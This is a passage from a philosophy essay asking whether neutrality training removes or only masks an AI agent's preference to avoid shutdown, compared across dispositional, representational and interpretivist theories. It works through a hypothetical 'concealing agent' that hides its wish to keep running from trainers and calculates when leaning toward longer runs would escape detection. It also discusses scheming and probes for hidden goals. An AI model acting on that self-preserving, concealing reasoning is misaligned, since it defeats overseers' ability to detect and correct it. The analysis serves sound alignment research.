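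The concealing agent fits most of the profile for wanting to keep running. It looks for signs that its trainers are watching, plans around them, and would presumably reject any goal that required it to shut down early. It lacks only the tendency to reach openly for the button. The gated agent is harder to classify because its description doesn't specify what the gate blocks. If the gate only stops the quantity from affecting the final choice, and the quantity still influences what the agent attends to or how it plans, the agent is something like the dieter. If the quantity affects nothing, the agent fits hardly any of the profile. Schwitzgebel calls a person's feeling of desire only a "wraith" of a desire if it has no connection to the other dispositions, and a quantity inside a network that rises and falls without affecting anything seems to be even less than that.

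Feelings are a complication, since it is controversial whether an AI agent could have any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a dispositional theory "wide" if it requires dispositions to have conscious experiences and "narrow" if it doesn't. They prefer the narrow kind, partly because someone could apparently act out of duty without taking pleasure in it. On a wide theory, an agent without experiences might have at best a borderline preference for staying on, however clever and determined it was. A narrow theory is enough for predicting what an agent will do.

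### The concealing agent in numbers

Suppose the concealing agent chooses between trajectory lengths many times. If it always chooses the long one instead of choosing at random, it gains extra running time that it values at 1. But its trainers may detect the pattern and retrain it, and it would then lose a great deal of future running time, which it currently values at 50. If it thinks the probability of detection is *p*, and it keeps what it has gained even if caught, its expected gain from favoring long trajectories is 1 − 50*p*.

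| Probability of detection, as the agent sees it | Expected gain from favoring long trajectories |
|---|---|
| 50% | −24 |
| 10% | −4 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 |

The agent acts neutral when it puts the probability of detection above 2%, and favors long trajectories when it puts the probability lower. The continuation value, which is how much the agent values running time, is the same at 10% as at 1%, but at 10% the agent's beliefs about detection keep that value from affecting its behavior.

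The threshold is the agent's potential gain divided by its potential loss, so a larger gain raises it. If the extra running time were worth 10, the agent would pursue it at any probability of detection below 20%. If it were worth 60, the agent would pursue it even if it were certain to be caught. In principle, trainers could therefore reveal the preference by offering a larger gain as well as by appearing not to watch, although an unusually generous offer might reasonably lead the agent to raise its estimate of *p*.

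The agent could also favor the long trajectory slightly. If it chose the long trajectory 56% of the time, its neutrality score would still be about 0.99. Over 100 choices, it would pick the long trajectory about 56 times, which is well within the range of chance for a fair coin. Over 1,000 choices, it would do so about 560 times, almost four standard deviations above 500, which trainers would be unlikely to miss. If the value of a lean is proportional to its size, this one is worth only 0.12 to the agent. Given the same loss from retraining, the lean is then worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 0.24%, so a cautious agent may decide not to risk it.

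The concealing agent is disposed to choose the long trajectory when it gets the chance, but its belief about detection masks this disposition. It is also disposed to do whatever it thinks will keep it running. This broader disposition is not masked, since the agent shows it in every test by choosing at random. On Stalnaker's definition, the desire to keep running consists of this broader disposition. One could therefore say that the agent acts on its preference all the time and that its trainers fail to recognize what it is doing.

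Suppose the removed agent also believes that its trainers will retrain any agent that favors long trajectories. If that belief is true, the removed agent's random choices tend to keep it running too, even though it doesn't care whether it keeps running. Stalnaker's definition would then give both agents the same desire if we considered only their actual beliefs, so we have to consider what they would do with other beliefs. If both came to believe the probability of detection was 1%, the concealing agent would start choosing long trajectories every time, while the removed agent would still choose at random.

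This lets the dispositionalist attribute a preference even to a version of the agent that is too suspicious for any evidence to convince it. Suppose that whatever it sees, it thinks there is at least a 30% chance of detection, and that it dismisses as a trick any offer large enough to be worth that risk. It will then choose at random in every possible test, so a strict behaviorist has to say that it has no preference about length. A dispositionalist can still ask what it would do if it thought the probability was 1%. If it would then press the button, it has a masked preference for long trajectories. The supposition is far-fetched, since nothing the agent could observe would lower its estimate that far, but it is no more far-fetched than Lewis's supposition that the sorcerer's glass keeps its structure. No choice of inputs could confirm the preference, since the agent would believe neither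 an assurance of safety nor an offer of much more running time. Whether it has the preference depends on how its beliefs and values combine inside the network.

### Masks inside the agent

In the standard examples, finks and masks are usually outside the thing that has the disposition, as the packing is outside the glass. In the gated agent, a single network's weights encode both the gate and the quantity it blocks. Philosophers dispute whether an intrinsic mask of this kind is possible. If it isn't, training erased the gated agent's preference, even though the quantity still rises.

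Handfield and Bird think that intrinsic finks and masks are impossible. They change Lewis's story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it an intrinsic property that would make it lose its structure if struck. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. For masks, they compare two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant, so he mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk to break down the lactose before it can make him ill. The lactase masks his intolerance but doesn't remove it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, which does the same job, but he is not lactose intolerant, and nobody would say that he has an intolerance with a natural mask.

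Choi offers a test that gives the same results. If we are unsure whether a thing has a disposition, we should ask whether some possible intrinsic duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, clearly has it. The sorcerer's protected glass passes because it has duplicates with no sorcerer nearby, while the enchanted glass fails because every duplicate of it is also enchanted. A neural network is easy to duplicate by copying its weights, but every copy of the gated agent has the gate, so the agent fails the test too.

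The concealing agent is a different case, even though its beliefs are as internal to it as a gate would be. A copy of it that found convincing evidence that nobody was watching would head for the button. Handfield and Bird's objection applies to interfering states that are both intrinsic and relatively permanent, and an ordinary belief about detection changes with the evidence. Someone who follows Guala can also avoid appealing to a mask by including the belief in the conditions for the disposition, and say that the agent is disposed to choose long trajectories when it thinks it is safe. The case for a hidden preference is weaker if no evidence could convince the agent, because its suspicion is then as permanent as a gate.

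Choi, Handfield and Bird can all still accept that the quantity in the gated agent exists. Choi compares dispositions with categorical properties, such as shape. A triangle that would turn into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners is still a triangle, even though the mechanism that would change it is its own. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* develops this into a way of telling the two kinds of property apart, on which only categorical properties can have intrinsic finks. On this view, the quantity in the gated agent would be like the triangle's shape. The network has it whether or not it makes any difference, but it is a mistake to call it a preference.

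Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and Lauren Ashwell are among those who think that intrinsic finks or masks are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists an unpublished manuscript by Bird among the criticisms of the view he had defended with Handfield. Intrinsic masks are appealing partly because we can often point to the feature that normally gives things the disposition. The enchanted glass, for example, has the molecular structure of a fragile glass. A less magical example is a spectacle lens that is clear in the dark but turns opaque the instant any light reaches it. While the lens is in the dark, it is at least tempting to say that it is disposed to let light through, although its own chemistry would take that disposition away.

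Lewis's analysis allows for intrinsic finks. He accepts that one glass can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, because of two different properties, as long as one of the dispositions is finkish. But the gated agent has a mask, not a fink, so on his analysis it lacks the plain disposition to favor long trajectories. If a longer trajectory becomes available and the quantity stays in place, the agent still doesn't favor that trajectory. Lewis could say that the agent is disposed to favor long trajectories *when the gate isn't working*, and that the removed agent has no such disposition. If the training had instead produced a mechanism that wiped out the quantity whenever a longer trajectory appeared, then on his analysis the agent would have had the plain disposition all along. It seems odd to give such different answers about two agents that nobody could tell apart by their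 choices, and this is some reason to agree with Lewis that much of the disagreement about masks is about how to classify cases.

Desires may give a better reason to accept intrinsic masks than glasses do. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, points out that people often have conflicting desires and argues that these involve conflicting dispositions to behave. For example, someone can want coffee for its taste but also want to refrain because she needs to sleep. If she refrains, her own desire to sleep has kept her desire for coffee from showing, but we would still say that she wanted the coffee.

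Handfield and Bird could reply that a wish to sleep comes and goes, and that she will drink coffee in the morning. But the conflict can be permanent. A recovering alcoholic may refuse every drink for the rest of her life and still want one, and it would be strange to tell her that her resolve had made her desire impossible. This seems right, and it counts against the claim that desires can never have intrinsic masks. But it only partly supports the claim that the gated agent has a hidden preference. We believe the alcoholic because she has cravings, avoids bars and thinks about drinking more than she would like. A gated agent would be comparable if its hidden quantity affected its attention and plans. If the gate blocks every effect of the quantity, the agent has none of the features that lead us to say the alcoholic still wants a drink, so it is more like Jim.

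Whether a disposition is present also depends on which object we are asking about. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium with a safety mechanism that drops moderating rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the system of uranium, rods and safety mechanism isn't. Similarly, one could say that the part of the network in front of the gate is disposed to bring about button-pressing, although the agent as a whole isn't. This makes sense if the gate is a distinct component, but it may not be. In a neural network the same weights can do several jobs, so there may be no way to remove the gate without changing the rest of the agent, and no ungated part to attribute the disposition to.

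Clarke also objects that Choi's test contradicts itself when something outside the object would disable the intrinsic fink. A similar problem arises for masks. Suppose one copy of the gated agent runs on a server where a separate program will delete the gate as soon as a longer trajectory becomes available. That copy would press the button every time, which suggests that it has the disposition. An identical copy on a server without the program would not press it, yet duplicates should have the same dispositions. Choi's side can answer that the program works like Martin's electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live in time for the touch. On this answer, deleting the gate gives the agent a new preference. A defender of intrinsic masks will say that deleting the gate only allows the agent to act on a preference it already had.

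### Having a preference and being able to acquire one

If we count what an agent would do after someone deleted part of it, it is unclear which other alterations we should count. Behaviorists had a reason to ignore such alterations, since counting all of them would give every agent every preference, and dispositionalists have the same problem. After enough training that rewarded pressing the button, an agent whose preference had been removed, or even a network with random weights, would press it every time. If that were sufficient for a masked preference, every network would have one.

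By the reasoning in Lewis's treatment of the electro-fink, the removed agent can acquire a continuation value but doesn't have one. A dead wire attached to the device would conduct electricity if anything touched it, but it is still dead because it doesn't yet have a property of its own that would combine with the touch to make current flow. The device would have to supply that property, just as retraining would have to supply the new weights that cause the agent to press the button. The old weights contribute, since the agent still needs to see the board and move around it, but Lewis requires a complete cause, and the old weights are not a complete cause of the preference for long trajectories.

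To see how the gated agent differs, suppose that a network gets a signal of 1 when the delay button leads to a longer trajectory. One path through the network multiplies the signal by 3 and adds the result to the activation for pressing. If the two options are otherwise level, the odds of pressing are e³ to 1, a probability of about 95%. Neutrality training has to reduce the gap between the activations to 0, and it could do this in different ways.

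It could reduce the weight on this path from 3 to 0. The agent then presses half the time, and no masked preference remains. Or it could leave the weight at 3 and add another path that multiplies the same signal by −3. The two paths sum to 0, so the agent again presses half the time. But a basis for the old preference remains, and if someone cut the new path, the agent would go back to pressing 95% of the time without learning anything.

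Training could also erase part of the preference and mask the rest. For example, it might reduce the weight on the old path to 1 and add a new path with a weight of −1. Cutting the new path would then leave a gap of 1, and the agent would press about 73% of the time. Since training usually changes many weights by small amounts, a mixed result like this seems at least as likely as erasure or masking alone. Asking whether the preference was erased or masked would then wrongly assume that only one of them had happened.

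The distinction is harder to apply when the alteration is itself a bit of training. Suppose a short period of ordinary reward brings the button-pressing back. The training may have mostly uncovered an existing preference by weakening the path with the negative weight, or mostly built a new one by strengthening a weak positive path. Lewis's example of a glass with only half of what it takes to break shows why a quick return is limited evidence that the preference was there all along. An agent may keep a good detector for longer trajectories and lack only the connection from the detector to the button. It could then reacquire its old preference very quickly, but on Lewis's analysis it would not have the preference until it did.

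Cutting a path can also mislead. Removing the right few weights will make almost any network favor one action, because its activations depend on many contributions that balance each other. If the agent started pressing every button after the cut, that would only mean that the cut had damaged it. The cut would have uncovered a continuation value only if the agent then pressed the button when pressing led to a longer trajectory and left it alone when pressing led to a shorter one.

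## Preference as an internal state that drives choice

On a representational account, a preference is an internal state that is about something and helps cause the agent's choices. The choices are evidence of the preference, as a fever is evidence of an infection. What is inside a network therefore matters in its own right, whereas a dispositionalist cares about the paths inside it because of what the agent would do if someone cut them. Representational views are common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schwitzgebel, who rejects representationalism about belief but estimates that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of it.

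### Pain without pain behavior

Logical behaviorists held that talk about minds is really talk about what people do or would do. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, answers them by comparing pain with a disease. After scientists traced polio to a virus, doctors decided that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. Putnam thinks the word kept its meaning, because "polio" had always meant whatever disease normally caused those symptoms. He argues that pain is likewise what normally causes people to wince and scream, and that a cause can exist without its usual effects.

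Hilary Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who believe, for ideological reasons, that it is important not to show pain. The adults have trained themselves not to wince, sweat or grit their teeth, and they mention their pain only in a pleasant, even voice. After millions of years, their children are born with the same beliefs, so nobody shows pain involuntarily. In a further version, the inhabitants of the "X-world" won't even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may still think that he will scream and disgrace his family if the pain lasts another minute.

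Putnam concludes that nothing about a person's behavior follows from the bare fact that he is in pain, because his behavior also depends on his beliefs, desires and ideals. The same seems true of preference. If we know only that an agent prefers to keep running, we can't infer which trajectory lengths it will choose. An agent with certain beliefs about its trainers will choose lengths at random to conceal its preference, as Putnam's super-spartans conceal their pain.

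Putnam's story defeats strict behaviorism but is a weaker objection to a dispositional account. Putnam imagines a super-spartan who gives up the ideology, starts to show pain in the normal way, and reports that the pain is no worse than before. A dispositionalist can say that the other super-spartans have the same disposition but their ideology masks it. The story also gives no more support for attributing a preference to the gated agent than the case of the recovering alcoholic did, since an X-worlder's pain has many effects on his thoughts, even though none of them is public.

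### Wanting without any disposition to act

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) presents a harder case for dispositionalists. His Weather Watchers are intelligent, feeling creatures rooted to the ground. They care a great deal about the weather, and one of them may long for rain and be disappointed when the sky clears. But they can't move or act in any other way, and they have no disposition to do so. If they want rain, wanting can't be a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds on this point.

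A dispositionalist may reply that a Weather Watcher would bring about rain if it could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, argues that this makes dispositions too easy to find. If we count what someone would do given any power whatever, every desire comes with a disposition, even a desire that no action could help to satisfy. A similar objection applies to how the dispositionalist treats the concealing agent that no evidence could convince. To find a masked preference in that agent, the dispositionalist had to ask what it would do if it held a belief that nothing could lead it to hold.

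The Weather Watchers are less useful as support for a representational account. Strawson ties wanting to pleasant and unpleasant experience, a claim for which Roughley finds little argument, and the story is convincing mainly because the Weather Watchers have feelings. Without the longing and the disappointment, a Weather Watcher would have only an inner signal that varied with the rain, as a rain gauge does, and it is hard to see why we should call that signal a desire. An AI agent may have no feelings, so a representationalist who wants to attribute preferences to it has to say what else makes an inner state a preference.

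### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could converse as well as a person. Its programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Because it produces its replies this way, Block thinks it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

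A lookup table could copy the concealing agent too. Its makers would work out what the agent would do after every possible history of observations and store the answers. The table would choose lengths at random in tests and head for the button after any history that would have convinced the original agent that its training was over. But no part of the table would estimate the probability of detection or assign a value to running time. On a representational account, the table has no preference about length, although it is exactly as dangerous as the agent. A dispositionalist who counts only dispositions to behave has to say that the two have the same preference.

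Thornley and colleagues' tabular agents are small, real lookup tables. Their tables of action probabilities contain no separate state that represents trajectory length and favors more of it. A representational account therefore implies that even the default agents didn't prefer long trajectories, despite pressing the button, and this implication seems right.

The table example is less troubling in practice for richer behavior, because the table would be too large to build. An agent that received one of ten possible observations at each of 20 timesteps could go through 10^20 different histories, and the table would need an entry for each. Any machine we could build to behave like the concealing agent would have to use far less storage. The most obvious way to do that is to estimate the outcomes of possible actions and compare them. So flexible behavior is good evidence of inner states, though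 it doesn't guarantee them.

### Explaining a pattern of dispositions

In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum draw on psychology to criticize Schwitzgebel's account of belief and propose that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations. On their view, such a relation counts as belief because of how people acquire, store and change these representations. For example, people who notice a conflict between two of their beliefs often feel uncomfortable and revise one of them. A dispositionalist can add this tendency to the dispositions that make up a belief, but a representationalist can explain it by how the states interact.

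The same argument applies to preference. A single state that assigns value to running time would explain why the concealing agent's various tendencies occur together, and we would expect weakening that state to weaken them all.

This is a good reason to look for inner causes, but it doesn't show that the word "preference" refers to them. Schwitzgebel can accept that such causes exist and still hold that the desire consists of the dispositions they support. Only examining a given network could settle whether these tendencies have one common cause or several unrelated ones.

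### What an agent would need inside it

The representationalist Jerry Fodor held that a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if the states it describes have content that the world can match or fail to match, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalizations of common-sense psychology. By this standard, a continuation value is a state that carries information about trajectory length, treats longer trajectories as better, and is of a kind that drives choices when nothing blocks it. The second feature distinguishes a preference from an estimate. An agent deciding which coins to collect needs to know how much time it has, but a state that only supplies this information doesn't favor longer or shorter trajectories.

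Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing systems easily meet Fodor's conditions. Their main example is a group of "language agents" that Park and colleagues made in 2023 by building a language model into a larger system that stores memories and makes plans. Each agent lives in a simulated town and has a plain-English file of what it has observed and what it wants. When an agent plans its day, the system gives the relevant lines to the language model. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

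We can build the three hypothetical agents in the same way. Suppose an agent's file contains the line "You desire to keep running" and the agent has been acting on it. To make the removed agent, we delete the line. To make the concealing agent, we keep the line and add a second one stating that the trainers will delete the first if the agent favors long runs. To make the gated agent, we keep the line but change the step that selects lines for the language model so that it always skips this one.

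The last of these agents probably no longer wants to keep running, just as a person doesn't necessarily still want what their old diary says they wanted. But the line is intact, and it would affect the agent's choices again as soon as the selection step was repaired.

### Information that a network carries and information that it uses

Most neural networks don't store their desires in a readable form, so researchers have to work out what the activations represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Li and colleagues then trained "probes", separate classifiers that used the model's activations to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

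That doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from them. Or the model might have information about the board that it never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

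The worry about probes is more serious for trajectory length. A gridworld agent takes the board as input, and the board determines the available lengths, so a good probe could recover them from any layer that preserves enough of the input. A neutral agent also needs this information to work out which coins it can reach before shutdown. If a probe can recover trajectory length from the gated agent, it can probably recover it just as well from the removed agent.

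A probe can find information that a network carries but doesn't use, as a very small network shows. Let *C* be the advantage in coins of pressing the button, and let *L* be 1 if pressing leads to a longer trajectory and 0 if it doesn't. One unit has the activation *C* + *L* and another has *C* − *L*. The network adds the two to get the difference between its activations for pressing and for not pressing. The sum is 2*C*, so trajectory length doesn't affect the choice, but a probe that takes half the difference between the units recovers *L* exactly. If a researcher raises the first unit by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the probe's reading goes up by 1 but the agent's choice stays the same.

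A well-chosen intervention can also show that a network uses a state. Increasing a state that favors longer trajectories should make the agent press a button that delays shutdown and avoid a button that brings it forward. Testing only the first button isn't enough, because a state that makes the agent press any button would also pass that test.

While the gate works, changing the quantity would not change the gated agent's choice, so even a well-chosen intervention would reveal no preference. A researcher would have to disable the gate first and then vary the quantity.

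### Experiments on goal-like states

Researchers have found and edited internal states that resemble goals, though none of the following experiments concerns trajectory length. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes toward cheese. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location and could partly control where the mouse went by editing them.

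Language models also have states that represent what they are about to do. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, when it writes poetry, it activates features for rhyming words before it writes the line that leads to them. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a planned word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This is a convincing example of a state that drives behavior toward a result, but the aim lasts for only one line.

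Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for more general preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, calculated utilities that fit the choices, and trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' activations. The probes show that a model's activations contain information about its preferences but, like the Othello probes, they don't by themselves show that the model's choices depend on the state the probe reads.

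Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can realize the same goal.

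The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It shows at most that separately trained networks don't encode a goal in a common way that these classifiers could learn to detect. Li and colleagues instead read the activations of a single network while it worked on known inputs. Sorting points is also a poor example of pursuing a goal. Researchers could presumably tell the two kinds of network apart by watching how they sorted new points, so the classifiers missed a real difference.

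Rajcic and Søgaard raise a better objection, which is that a mouse may learn to search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. What the mouse is looking for then depends partly on its surroundings. Similarly, if an internal state drove Cullen and colleagues' default language model to press the delay button, that state could have been about the button, the larger coin behind it or the length of the run. To find out which, researchers would have to use new prompts, such as ones in which delaying shutdown leads to a smaller coin, and see when the state becomes active and what changing it does.

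Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have representations but undecided about whether they have desires. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, so they ask whether a state that doesn't guide behavior stably across prompts can count as a belief. The same doubt applies to desires. They still think the matter will be easier to settle for a representationalist than for someone who relies on behavior, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

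### Objectives in behavior and objectives in the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes what an agent seems to want from what drives it, for trained systems that search through possible actions or plans. A system's behavioral objective is the one its behavior appears to pursue, roughly what an ideal observer would infer from watching it. Its mesa-objective is the one it represents internally and uses to compare options. Someone who saw only the concealing agent's tests would infer that it aimed to collect coins and didn't care about length, but internally it compares options by how much running time they offer. The quantity in the gated agent is not part of a mesa-objective, because no search uses it.

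The distinction assumes that there is an objective inside the system to find. In a report on AIs that scheme, Carlsmith contrasts two ways an AI might be goal-directed. In the "clean" case, its cognition divides into a goal and an all-purpose engine for pursuing goals, and training can replace the goal without changing the engine. In the "messy" case, its apparent goals emerge from a tangle of heuristics and impulses triggered by particular situations, and it is hard to separate what it values from what it believes and what it can do. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in between, since they sometimes plan deliberately and sometimes grab a cookie without having decided to.

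If an agent's continuation value is held in a single internal state, whether training removed the value depends on what that state contains afterward. In another agent, the value might consist of a habit of heading for delay buttons and a separate tendency to plan as if more time were always useful. Training could remove the habit and leave the tendency, and then no single state would determine whether the agent still had the preference.

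Carlsmith tentatively suggests that scheming requires the cleaner kind of goal-directedness, because a schemer's good behavior has to depend on calculating what serves its real goal. If so, a representationalist has the best chance of finding a hidden preference in the most dangerous kind of agent, the schemer.

He also doubts that a messy agent could always hide its values without doing its work less well. His example is an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The advocate will probably do the job less well than someone who enjoys it, however hard he tries. In the same way, a messy agent hiding a preference might collect fewer coins whenever it had picked a short run. Its usefulness score might then reveal the preference even though its neutrality score was perfect.

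### Finding any structure in any system

The main difficulty for the account is that we need a way to map activations to what they represent before we can say that a state represents trajectory length. Putnam once suggested that preferring one thing to another means having a certain functional organization, which could be built into almost any material. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he later argued that such organization is too easy to find.

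Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. Over six seconds, a rock passes through six slightly different physical states as its atoms move. If "A" means any of the rock's states from seconds 1, 3 and 5, and "B" means any of its states from seconds 2, 4 and 6, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. With other definitions, it would match some other machine.

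Putnam argued that in a system with inputs and outputs, a mapping like this can supply any inner structure that fits the system's behavior. Defining mental states by their inner structure would then be no different from behaviorism. The representational treatment of the gated and removed agents would fail, because the two behave alike on every possible input if the gate always holds, and with a sufficiently contrived mapping we could find a continuation value in both.

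David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping must also correctly describe what the system would have done if it had started in a different state or received different inputs. The mapping for the rock covers only the states the rock actually passed through. Chalmers also required the separate parts of a complex computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, which rules out just relabeling states of the whole system.

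Interventions on a network test claims about what it would have done, but they don't avoid Putnam's problem if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Denis Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changing one of the network's internal states has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. They proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that some mapping will match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which could not work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A flexible enough mapping still matched the models to an algorithm for this task in 100% of interventions, so the match must have come from the mapping rather than the models.

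In practice, most researchers allow only linear mappings, in which a variable corresponds to a direction in activation space. Putnam relied on a similar restriction in 1965. He imagined scientists detecting waves from the brains of X-worlders and finding that a "relatively simple decoding scheme" turns them into coherent English sentences about pain. Only some causes could produce such waves. A complicated scheme would have been much weaker evidence of pain, because the scheme itself might have produced the English. Putnam also allowed that later evidence could overturn this reading, such as a second set of waves that decoded as boasts about fooling the scientists with the first.

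Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly, which might not always be true. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard favor another approach, looking at generalization and prediction. A mapping that researchers fit to one set of boards should also predict the effects of interventions on new boards. Researchers could also fit the same kind of mapping to an agent trained with DReST from the start and never rewarded for staying on. If they found an equally convincing continuation value there, they would have no reason to believe in the one they found in the gated agent.

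These restrictions rule out the rock and the random networks, but they don't settle every case. In the small network with activations *C* + *L* and *C* − *L*, a longer trajectory raises one unit and lowers the other. Both units push toward pressing, so the two effects cancel, which sounds like a preference and a gate. But we can also describe the network by the sum and difference of the two units. Length then affects only the difference, and the output doesn't depend on it, which sounds like an agent that notices length and doesn't care about it.

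Both descriptions are linear and exact. We might favor the one in terms of units because a researcher can cut each unit separately, but representations in real networks are often spread across many units. If the gate isn't a distinct component, the network's structure may not determine whether the agent has a blocked preference or no preference.

### The representationalist's answer about the three agents

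The removed agent has no continuation value, as long as no other state has taken over the job.

The concealing agent has a hidden preference, and a representationalist can explain this more easily than a behaviorist or a dispositionalist can. The agent has a state that places a value on running time, and that state helps cause its neutral behavior in every test. The same is true of the version that would not believe it was unobserved, whatever the evidence. An experiment could still test that version. A researcher who found where the network stores its estimate of the probability of detection could lower that estimate directly and see whether the agent moved toward the button.

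Representationalists could disagree about whether the gated agent still has a continuation value. The argument that it does starts from the fact that the gate is inside the agent but outside the quantity. Handfield and Bird's doubts about intrinsic masks therefore don't apply to the quantity itself, which can keep its power to drive choices while something else in the network blocks its effect.

Another argument is based on the quantity's history. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss theories on which a state's content depends on what a selection process produced it to do, and they argue that training can count as selection. In the gated agent's first training stage, the quantity presumably survived because it led the agent toward longer runs, which earned reward. We could say that this is still its function, just as a heart that has stopped is still an organ for pumping blood. But the second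 training stage was also a selection process, and it favored a network in which the quantity makes no difference. The quantity may therefore have lost its function, as the eyes of blind cave fish have.

Fodor's third condition gives a clearer answer, which, as in Schwitzgebel's account, depends on how much the gate blocks. If the quantity still affects the agent's attention and plans, much of what we ordinarily say about someone who wants something and holds back is true of the agent, and we can reasonably say it has a masked preference. If the quantity affects nothing, it still carries information about length, but the agent doesn't want to keep running, just as a language agent doesn't want what is written on a line it never reads. The quantity is then better described as what is left of a preference. Its presence still matters, because deleting the gate would turn it back into a preference.

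## Preference as the best interpretation of behavior

On an interpretivist view, an agent wants something because the best overall interpretation of its behavior assigns it that desire, and no particular part of the agent has to correspond to the desire. A representationalist, by contrast, thinks that we can interpret the agent as wanting something because a state inside it functions as a desire. Behaviorism ties each preference to its own pattern of choice, whereas an interpretivist assigns beliefs and preferences together and judges them by how well they jointly make sense of everything the agent does. AI systems can meet this standard fairly easily. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretivist theory implies that language agents have beliefs and desires.

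### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when. But the speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so the interpreter has to work out both at once. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, which is known as the principle of charity. He later extended the method to preferences, starting from which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. He held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. If two interpretations fit equally well, he thought they might only be different ways of describing the same facts, as Fahrenheit and Celsius are for temperature. He also thought that only creatures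 with language have beliefs and desires, so on his view a gridworld agent has no preferences to erase.

In 1974 David Lewis posed a similar problem, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis answered that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does and should be roughly the ones we would expect in someone with his history. He later added that their contents should be natural rather than contrived, because otherwise some strange desires would fit Karl's behavior just as well as ordinary ones. The physical facts include facts about Karl's brain, and Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states with typical causes and effects, so two agents that behave alike on every input could still want different things.

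Daniel Dennett was more willing to set aside what is inside the agent. We take the "intentional stance" toward a thing when we predict its behavior by asking what it ought to believe and want and what it would then be rational to do. Dennett held that if this works reliably, the thing has beliefs and desires. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The complaint was accurate and would have helped an opponent, but no part of the program contained that instruction. The tendency came from many rules working together. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. A preference can be real in this sense without a matching inner part, because the pattern is in the behavior.

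The neutrality score is an entropy that measures how patterned an agent's choices of length are. If an agent chooses evenly at random, recording 1,000 of its choices takes about 1,000 bits, and no description is likely to shorten the record. If it chooses the long option 95 times in 100, someone who knows this can record the choices in about 290 bits. At 56 times in 100, the saving is only about 10 bits, and stating the percentage takes roughly half of that. An interpreter has no pattern to describe in a perfectly neutral agent's choices of length, but there might be one elsewhere in its behavior, for example if it checks who is watching before it chooses.

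### Quasi-desires

Most philosophers don't accept that being interpretable in the right way is enough for having beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore introduces the term "quasi-desire", which lets us describe systems as interpretivists do without accepting interpretivism. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behavior is interpretable as desiring that thing, according to an appropriate interpretation scheme. Interpretivists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't say whether a system with quasi-desires has any real desires. Even simple systems can have quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as desiring to cover the apartment.

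If the gate in the gated agent holds on every input, the gated agent and the removed agent have the same quasi-desires, and neutrality training has erased the quasi-desire to keep running in both. Chalmers deliberately defines quasi-desires in a way that leaves open whether the training also erased a *desire*.

The definition also doesn't specify which interpretation schemes are appropriate, and whether the concealing agent has a quasi-desire to keep running depends on the scheme. It has none under a scheme that covers only its behavior in tests, but a strong one under a scheme that also covers what it would do if it were convinced that nobody was watching.

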